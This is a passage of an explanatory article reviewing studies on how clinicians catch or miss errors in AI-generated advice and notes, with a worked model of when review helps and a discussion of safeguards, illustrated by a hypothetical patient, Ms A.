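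An earlier vignette trial in *JAMA* did measure how clinicians performed alone. McKnight's Senior Living reports that their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Compared with that baseline, it was 2.9 percentage points higher with predictions from a standard AI model and 11.3 points lower with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

Vignette studies could overstate or understate how often doctors catch errors in a clinic. Errors are harder to catch in a vignette because someone has already selected the facts, and the doctor can't ask the patient another question or remember how she looked when she answered. But the Lahore physicians had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case, knew that someone would mark their work, and received flawed advice far more often than a working tool would give it. They might have checked less in a busy clinic with a tool that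 is nearly always right.

### Mammograms, skin conditions and autism

The largest effects come from a breast imaging study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

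When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half of these images wrong. The run of ten correct suggestions may have contributed to these errors, though the experiment can't show by how much.

Studies that plant errors may test clinicians on mistakes a real model might never make. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own mistakes instead. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers from CORA, a tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could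 then change their own answers.

With CORA's help, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought that at least one did.

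The numbers are small, and the cases were grouped by the physicians' own judgements, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may simply have been harder to recognise. Still, the result matters for any tool that links its statements to a source. If Ms A's draft linked "perfectionism" to a transcript line containing the word, a hurried reviewer might take the link as proof, even if the clinician had said the word and Ms A had answered "not really".

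The study closest to mental health formulation is *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians diagnosed autism with and without a decision support system. They were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The system may have failed on the harder cases, which could explain part of that gap. Clinicians were somewhat more confident when they used the system, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their confidence was not related to whether the system was right, so it would have been a poor guide to which diagnoses needed a second look.

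| Experiment | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* vignettes | 73.0% (no AI) | 61.7% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 79.7% (correct advice) | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 82.3% (correct advice) | 45.5% |
| Autism diagnosis | 62.5% (correct advice) | 40.0% |

The figures in the table agree on the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to rank specialties because the comparisons and the difficulty of the cases differ. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, agrees with them. It found 13 studies that reported results separately for right and wrong advice, and wrong advice often reduced accuracy. Clinicians still agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and experts were less likely to be misled, so clinicians'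 review did some good. Another scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies, and some cases where clinicians dismissed advice they should have taken.

### Editing notes and messages

Correcting a document differs from choosing a diagnosis because the reviewer must check many statements rather than accept or reject a single answer. Review can work well. *For the record* cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A wrong word in a dictated note often makes the sentence odd, which helps the reviewer notice it, but an omission gives no such clue. The same article describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

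Results for text written by large language models are less encouraging. The systematic review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of clinicians working with these models. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone, and the three studies that measured time found no overall saving. The reviewers describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain, but error rates this high would be surprising if clinicians' checks removed most errors.

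*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared ambient scribes' drafts of real notes with the final versions. When clinicians replaced a passage, they added hedging words such as "possibly" or "likely" more often than they removed them. Some reviewers evidently notice when a draft sounds too certain, as Ms A's sentence about perfectionism does. But the comparison covers only edited passages, so it doesn't show how many overconfident sentences clinicians left unchanged.

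It is also hard to tell whether clinicians catch errors in drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use, which suggests that they were reading them. But the usual measures, message length and the amount of text changed, don't show whether the clinician removed an error, because someone could shorten a reply and make it warmer without correcting a wrong dose.

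*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary care that offers some reassurance. The trial compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used an AI chatbot before the consultation with those of doctors whose patients had not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the AI's assessments.

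That is better evidence about daily practice than a vignette can give. But it covers all consultations together, and most of the chatbot's assessments may have been much like what the doctors would have written anyway. The test was not designed to show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

### What clinicians report about their own checking

Surveys can cover months of ordinary work, which experiments rarely do. In the Romanian hospital survey, users said they checked an average of 70% of AI output line by line, but individuals varied widely. Stoiacovici and colleagues also asked the 56 users whether they had ever met a clinically relevant error, defined as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had gone into the record uncorrected. Thirty-six (64%) said they had.

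Users who trusted the tools more reported checking less. The correlation was modest (−0.31), and with so few people the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.53 to −0.06. Users who had encountered an error said they checked 74% of output, compared with 64% among those who had not.

These results fit the idea that people relax when a tool seems reliable and become more careful after it fails. They would also fit if the careful checking came first, since clinicians who check carefully will find more errors and so trust the tool less, while those who skim will find few and see no reason to change. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

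The users' average trust in the tools' accuracy was only 44 out of 100, and 73% said they worried about factual errors, about the same share as among non-users. This worry evidently did not lead them to check everything. They estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day on documentation, and a full check would use up some of that time.

A doctor who checks 70% of output may be reviewing selectively rather than carelessly, for example by going through the drug list line by line and skimming the standard closing paragraph of a referral letter. Stoiacovici and colleagues say that their survey can't distinguish this from complacency. The survey also relies on clinicians' memory of their own diligence, which they may overstate, and it captures only the errors they noticed, so a clinician who missed every error would truthfully report none.

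### Formulations

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers catch errors in a machine-written case formulation, so writers on the subject have to rely on evidence from medicine. For example, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns psychologists about automation bias and cites a trial of physicians in support.

The nearest study is *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors* (Dai, Han and Xu, 2026). Five novice counsellors, all postgraduate students or recent graduates, wrote formulations before and after receiving help from GPT-4o. Supervisors who did not know which was which rated the assisted versions as more comprehensive and coherent, but not significantly more specific to the individual client. The researchers planted no errors, so the ratings don't show whether the counsellors noticed the model's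 mistakes or copied them. Coherence may also make mistakes in a formulation harder to see.

Part of the task would be fairly easy to test with planted errors. Researchers could remove Ms A's partner from a formulation, change her age at the overdose, or add a family history she never mentioned, and count how many reviewers noticed. The sentence about perfectionism is harder to test, because nobody can say for certain why she is unhappy. Researchers could still record whether a reviewer asked what evidence supported the claim, offered a competing explanation, or reworded it as a hypothesis to discuss with her.

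## How much a reviewer should defer

Reviewers can miss errors in a draft, and they can also introduce errors by changing correct statements. The value of review therefore depends on how many errors the draft contains, how often the reviewer corrects them, and how often the reviewer introduces new ones.

### When review improves a draft

Suppose that a share *a* of the statements in a draft are right. The reviewer has a chance *d* of fixing each wrong statement and a chance *f* of spoiling each right one. After review, the right statements are those the reviewer left alone, a(1 − f), plus the wrong ones the reviewer fixed, (1 − a)d:

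accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Subtracting the original accuracy, a, leaves (1 − a)d − af. Review therefore improves accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more statements than they spoil:

(1 − a)d > af

Suppose a reviewer fixes half of all errors (d = 0.5) and makes 2% of correct statements wrong (f = 0.02). If the drafts are 90% correct, 1,000 statements include 100 errors. The reviewer fixes 50 of them but introduces 18 new ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93.2%. If the drafts are 98% correct, 1,000 statements include only 20 errors. The reviewer fixes 10 but introduces about 20, so accuracy falls from 98% to 97.0%. Review lowers accuracy when the proportion of correct statements in the draft, a, is above d ÷ (d + f), which is about 96% here, because there are then too few errors to fix to make up for the new ones.

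This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a fabricated overdose in Ms A's record could do much more harm than a correct sentence that a reviewer has made slightly less precise. Suppose a missed error is ten times as harmful as a spoiled statement. Without review, the 20 errors in the 98% drafts amount to 200 units of harm. With review, the 10 remaining errors amount to 100 units and the spoiled statements add about 20, for a total of about 120. In this example, review reduces total harm whenever a missed error is more than about twice as harmful as a spoiled statement, even though it lowers the share of statements that are right.

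How much a reviewer should defer to the tool depends on the statement. If a reviewer changes a correct dose to a wrong one, the result is as dangerous as a wrong dose from the tool.

*d* and *f* are not fixed either. As tools improve, the remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely find one may look less carefully, so *d* may fall as *a* rises. The formula can also cover omissions if each relevant fact in the source record counts as an item that the draft either includes or misses. The missing remark about Ms A's partner then counts as an error, which the reviewer can fix by adding the remark.

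### Two tests of the formula

The published counts in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues imply that the tool, CORA, was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (d = 0.34) and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (f = 0.10). Putting these values into the formula gives 82.6%, the physicians' accuracy with CORA's help. They would have been about five percentage points more accurate if they had accepted every answer from CORA.

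Those physicians answered multiple-choice questions before they saw CORA's answers, so they were combining two opinions rather than correcting a draft. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary review in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Google's g-AMIE system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 text consultations, then drafted a note with a diagnosis and a plan. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians did the same task with the same scenarios. Experienced primary care physicians then edited all the notes without knowing who had written them, with the full transcript beside each note. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

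The edits improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. They improved the early-career physicians' notes in 20% of scenarios and the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' notes in 16.7%. The formula predicts this pattern, because g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the two human groups, so there was less to correct.

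The editors thought about 40% of sections needed changes that were likely to matter clinically. Their edits did make the notes more complete, especially the human-written ones. The consultations were simulated, and most of the researchers were Google staff testing Google's own system. Even so, the results show that a skilled reviewer who has the source record can make a good draft worse.

### Clinicians and AI, apart and together

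In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a trial that drew attention to the question of whether a clinician with AI does better than the AI alone (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). They gave 50 physicians written cases and let half the physicians use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

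More recent trials have found that AI does help clinicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same set of cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the clinician's and comment on the differences. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with the tool when they went first, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

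*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could list up to three diagnoses for each case. Their lists included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

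| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (adapted GPT-4) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (CORA) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from the counts) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores are not comparable between rows because the tasks and marking schemes differ. The AI alone scored highest in each study, but its lead over the assisted clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues could have been due to chance. AI help also has benefits beyond diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

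The newest systems may widen the gap. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This advantage on unusually hard cases may not carry over to an ordinary referral for low mood.

The largest analysis of the question, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers many fields besides medicine. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

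The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

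They also found losses when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) but a small gain when people created something open-ended, such as a text (g = 0.19, not statistically significant). Writing a formulation is closer to the open-ended tasks, so trials of diagnosis may be a poor guide to it. Most of these experiments also predate today's language models. But a review of 52 studies in clinical settings, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, also concludes that AI helps clinicians but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The review found that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

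### Under-reliance and calibrated reliance

Clinicians in these studies lost much of the AI's advantage by rejecting advice that was right. In the kidney trial, participants gave 178 wrong initial answers where GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of them and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This probably overstates participants' resistance to bad advice, because the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was right too.

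Chanda and colleagues measured under-reliance and over-reliance using two rates from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues. The first is the share of cases in which a physician who was wrong adopted the tool's right answer. The second is the share in which a physician who was right kept their answer when the tool was wrong. Perfect reliance would make both rates 100%. The physicians scored 64.3% on the first and 64.6% on the second, so they were about equally prone to both failures. But CORA was usually right, so they had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Under-reliance left 61 wrong answers uncorrected, while over-reliance changed 17 right answers to wrong ones.

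Experts also under-rely on AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. In 499 assessments, the clinician's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's. When clinicians then accepted the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 31.7% when they rejected it. Professors of ear medicine rejected it more often than trainees did, but were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 15, so those may not all be cases of under-reliance.

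To rely on a tool only as much as is warranted, a reviewer who disagrees with it needs to estimate how likely each of them is to be right in this kind of case, and weigh the harm each possible mistake would do. The tool's overall accuracy is only a starting point for that estimate.

Some signals can help reviewers decide how far to defer. When most raters thought that at least one of CORA's citations supported its answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when none did. Physicians who gave more weight to supported answers were sensible to do so, even though it led them to accept some wrong ones. Some tools also display a confidence score, which helps only if answers with higher scores are more often right.

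### Agreement can be weak evidence

When a clinician and a tool reach the same conclusion, that is a reason to be surer of it, but a weaker one if they tend to make the same mistakes.

If a clinician and a tool each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4. When they agree, they will therefore be right about 94% of the time. But if every error comes from a fact missing from the record they both read, they will get the same 20 questions wrong and agree on all 100. An answer they agree on will then be right only 80% of the time, the same as an answer from either one alone.

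Most real cases lie between these extremes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors often made the same error as the AI even when they could not see its advice. With so many possible diagnoses, unrelated errors would be unlikely to match that often.

A reviewer who compares an AI's notes with the full transcript can confirm that they match, but may still lack important information because the AI never asked for it. The g-AMIE system, for example, asked about only 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important.

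A tool may also agree with a clinician because it was given the clinician's opinion first. Everett and colleagues asked their system for an independent analysis, but when clinicians entered their three diagnoses first, all three appeared in the AI's list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI produced its list first. If a psychologist tells a tool that she suspects perfectionism before asking for its view, the answer is not an independent second opinion.

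Ms A's supervisor is in a similar position if he reads only the draft. He may agree that perfectionism explains her low mood, but he doesn't know about her partner either. Nor would a second AI tool working from the same draft. A stronger check brings in new information. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate AI-assisted care plans at two Nigerian clinics. For Ms A, that information would have to come from the clinician who interviewed her or from Ms A herself.

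### The case for deferring to the more accurate party

If a tool is consistently more accurate than clinicians, letting them overrule it will tend to harm patients. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues take this view in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay from August 2026. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen and human correction to make the AI's work worse.

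The essay's evidence includes Vaccaro's meta-analysis and the trial by Goh and colleagues, according to epocrates' synopsis, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The essay also cites a test of 377 complex cases in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first 60% of the time, compared with 15.9% for internal medicine physicians on a subset of the cases. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of its four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

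Many of the models they cite are out of date, which probably makes their case look weaker than it is. A more serious problem is that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Ranji replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026) that better scores on tasks such as diagnosis do not necessarily mean better care, and points to a trial in Kenya.

In that trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients with or without AI support. The tool improved the quality of clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. The trial supports Ranji's caution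 about measures of quality, but it does not show that clinicians should keep the final say, because failures were so rare in both groups that there was little room for improvement, and no patients received care from AI alone.

For Ms A, this position would apply most clearly to a diagnosis. Suppose a tool suggests a depressive disorder and has been more accurate than psychologists on interviews like hers. A psychologist who disagrees should then have a specific reason, such as something Ms A said after the recording ended. A general sense that the tool is wrong would not be enough, especially since doctors often disagree with each other about psychiatric diagnoses.

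The tool's success with diagnoses would be no reason to trust its omission of her partner or its claim about perfectionism. A service would need separate evidence about how well the tool selects facts and explains problems.

### The case for keeping the clinician's judgement primary

Professional bodies generally want AI to stay in a supporting role. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

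Emergency care involves physical examination and procedures, so the example doesn't show who should have the last word on a written summary. A better argument for giving it to the clinician is that clinicians often have information that the tool lacks. They may remember an earlier episode that is not in the notes or have seen the patient hesitate, and they can ask another question when the record is unclear. In Golchini and colleagues' comparison of emergency "one-liners", reviewers found that physicians' summaries had more contextual nuance, although they preferred GPT-4o's overall.

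Someone also has to answer to the patient for the decision, and the law may require a clinician to make it, however accurate the tool is. But a clinician can be responsible for a decision and still give the tool's advice a lot of weight, just as a family doctor usually follows a specialist's recommendation.

Ms A's case shows the strength and the weakness of this position. The clinician who interviewed her may remember the remark about her partner, restore it and ask about her safety. No amount of confidence in the tool would justify leaving the remark out. But the same clinician might also dismiss a correct diagnosis of depression because it didn't fit their own theory, as many participants did with GPT-5's suggestions in the kidney trial. A supervisor who knows Ms A only from the draft has much less reason to put their own judgement first.

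### The case for dividing the work

The tool could instead do the tasks at which it is more accurate, and clinicians could do the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this might avoid the losses they found, since in more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the idea is promising but unproven.

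A service could divide Ms A's draft by the kind of statement it contains.

| Part of the draft | What the reviewer can check it against | How far to defer |
|---|---|---|
| "Sertraline" | The recording or transcript | A long way, if the tool has tested well on drug names |
| No mention of her partner | The whole interview | Not at all, since silence in a draft is not evidence |
| "Non-adherent" | Her reason for stopping | Very little, since the word leaves out her reason |
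| A diagnosis of depression, if the tool offers one | Published criteria and the interview | As far as tests on similar patients support |
| Perfectionism maintains her low mood | No settled answer | Treat it as a suggestion to explore |

Dividing work by type of patient is harder. A service might let AI summarise straightforward cases and ask clinicians to write up those involving abuse or a risk of suicide. But someone must first decide which type each case is, and they may get it wrong if they rely on the AI's draft. Without the remark about her partner, Ms A's case looks like fairly routine low mood. Whoever sorts the cases would have to use the interview itself, or questions about safety that the clinician asks every patient.

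This is still the most defensible of the three positions for mixed documents such as formulations, because reviewers decide how far to trust the tool based on the evidence for each kind of statement. They can also change the division as tools improve.

### Claims with no answer key

Nobody can calculate *a*, *d* or *f* for causal claims like the one about perfectionism, because there are no known right answers to check them against. A reviewer who deletes the sentence may have removed an error or a correct insight. Any reason to defer to the tool on such claims must therefore be something other than measured accuracy.

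A reviewer should first compare how well the explanation and its rivals fit the evidence. If stopping sertraline brought on Ms A's low mood, her mood should have worsened in the weeks or months after she stopped. If her partner's control of her money keeps it low, she might feel better when she has money of her own to spend. If perfectionism keeps it low, her mood should drop when she falls short of her own standards, and she should be able to describe such occasions. A reviewer can look for these patterns in the interview and ask about them at the next appointment. More than one explanation may be right.

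An explanation deserves more weight if it made a prediction that could have failed, which a diagram where everything causes everything else rarely does.

Ms A's own view matters as well, because she knows things about her life that neither the tool nor the clinician does. She may recognise an explanation at once or point out that it gets the order of events wrong. Her agreement would support an explanation but not prove it, since people sometimes accept a plausible account because a professional has offered it. If she is afraid of her partner, she may also find it safer to agree that perfectionism is the problem. The clinician should therefore speak to her alone and offer more than one possible explanation.

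Treatment provides another test, though a weak one in a single patient. Ms A might improve during therapy for perfectionism because of the therapist's support, a change at home, or simply the passage of time. If she doesn't improve, the explanation may still be right and the therapy unsuitable. A service could learn more by randomly assigning many patients to therapy based on either a machine-drafted formulation or a clinician's own, and comparing their outcomes. Better outcomes with the tool's formulations would be a good reason to give them more weight, though they would not show that any particular formulation was true.

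Without evidence of this kind, clinicians may not learn from experience when to trust the tool. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the estimate was uncertain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the result.

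Berger and colleagues also note that people learn poorly when feedback is delayed or noisy. Ms A's psychologist may wait months to see whether therapy works, and even then won't know whether the formulation was the reason. Having a persuasive explanation and little feedback is close to the conditions in which the combination did worst. The psychologist would do better to write "perfectionism may contribute" and record what Ms A said for and against it, so that the next clinician can see how much support the idea has.

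## Ways to make review work

Rewording a guess as "perfectionism may contribute" corrects one sentence in Ms A's draft but doesn't restore the remark about her partner. A service can help reviewers find such errors by changing what they see, the order they see it in, and how much time they have. Each safeguard works on only some errors, and several can make a reviewer trust a bad draft more.

### Writing an impression first

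Under this safeguard, the reviewer types brief notes into an empty box before the draft opens. The clinician who interviewed Ms A could take a minute to note the main facts, any risks and the most likely explanation for her low mood, then compare these notes with the draft. If the notes mention that her partner controls her money and the draft does not, the omission is easy to see. The clinician also forms their own view before reading about perfectionism in the draft, which should reduce anchoring.

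*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional view before seeing the AI's findings with those who saw the findings immediately. The second group's diagnoses matched the AI's more closely, even when the AI was wrong, but that group was also marginally more accurate and found the tool more useful.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before answering scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before seeing it. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

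Writing first can make clinicians anchor on their own answer instead of the machine's. Clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tended to stick to the list of diagnoses they had made without help. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found the same tendency among dermatologists. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%), but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

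These studies tested diagnosis, where a fixed opinion can keep a clinician from taking good advice. The argument for writing first is stronger for facts and risks, since a clinician who notes what Ms A said has no theory to defend. A service could require clinicians to write the facts and risks first and leave the explanation optional. Writing first won't help a supervisor who has never met Ms A, and it fails if a busy clinician types only "low mood, see draft".

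### Links to the source record

Each sentence in a draft can link to the transcript line or earlier note it is based on. This should help reviewers find fabrications and statements credited to the wrong speaker. If the link also plays the recording, reviewers can also catch misheard words.

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, piloted a simple version for patients admitted with heart failure. GPT-4o extracted relevant details from earlier notes and wrote a summary that ended with the type and date of each source note. Eight physicians then answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had the full record for every patient and also had the summary for half of them.

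The eight physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it. They answered 86.7% of questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, although seven of the eight thought the summaries would save them time.

When they had a summary, the physicians answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. For questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs, the figure was only 27.6%. The physicians seem to have understood that if the summary gave no reason, there might be none or the model might have missed it. The pilot included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the references helped anyone catch mistakes.

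Links can also make a wrong statement look sound. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians usually gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the tool's wrong one. The physicians judged that only 60.6% of the sources supported the tool's answer, which suggests that many links led to text that was merely on the same topic. Chanda and colleagues also cite research in which even random citations raised people's trust in AI answers. *PaperTrail* (2026), however, describes a study in which sources that people could verify reduced over-reliance on wrong answers.

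A useful link would open the whole exchange, including the clinician's question. A reviewer who clicked on "perfectionism" would then see both the word and Ms A's "not really". But no link can lead the reviewer to what the interview says about her partner, because the draft has no sentence about him or her. To find that omission, the reviewer would also need the unused parts of the interview to be marked.

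### Separating facts from inferences

Software could also label each statement as something the patient reported, something the clinician observed, or something the tool inferred. The labels are meant to help reviewers spot guesses that the draft presents as facts. In Ms A's draft, "stopped sertraline because of side effects" would be labelled as a patient report and "perfectionism maintains her low mood" as an inference.

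Labelling the source of each finding could expose an error reported in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the scribes included a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations, presenting the patient's account as the doctor's findings. If the software labelled those findings "observed by the clinician", a reviewer who remembered the phone call would have a good chance of noticing the error.

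No trial appears to have tested whether labelling statements as fact or inference improves review, and the two are hard to separate. Fox and colleagues cite a study of progress notes in which the proportion flagged for errors differed almost fourfold depending on whether reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported.

The labels may also contain the same errors they are meant to expose. If a scribe credits Ms A with the clinician's word "perfectionist", it will probably label perfectionism as something she reported. It would be safer for the software to label a statement "reported" only when it can link the statement to the patient's own words, and to treat everything else as an inference until the reviewer changes the label.

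### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows how likely the output is to be right, for example by giving a percentage or shading doubtful words. It is supposed to direct the reviewer's attention to the weakest parts of a draft.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often. Scoring each step made them less likely to search the internet or open the links provided. None of the signals reliably improved accuracy.

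The shading reflected the probability the model had assigned to each word as it wrote. A model can assign a high probability to a word even when the statement is wrong about the patient. It might give a low probability to the spelling of an unusual drug and a high one to the words of a sentence about perfectionism, because that sentence resembles thousands of others.

A signal could instead come from outside the model. A service could show reviewers the model's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), but that figure would be the same for every draft and couldn't show which sentences to check. The service could also have three other models rate each draft red, amber or green.

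A traffic light of this kind would probably work better in an experiment than in ordinary use. When researchers plant an error in one model's advice, other models are unlikely to share it, so their disagreement is a good warning. But when a model makes a mistake on its own, other models may make it too. For example, three models that read Ms A's draft without the interview could all give it a green light.

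### Explanations and rival formulations

A tool's explanations often fail to protect reviewers from its bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the biased model in the *JAMA* vignette trial still reduced clinicians' accuracy when they saw a visual explanation of its predictions. It also cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

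In an experiment with radiologists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that step-by-step reasoning from the model helped more than a list of alternative diagnoses. The paper suggests that the steps helped radiologists judge whether the model's answer was right. A radiologist can compare a step with the image, but a reviewer of a formulation has much less to compare with the claim that perfectionism maintains Ms A's low mood.

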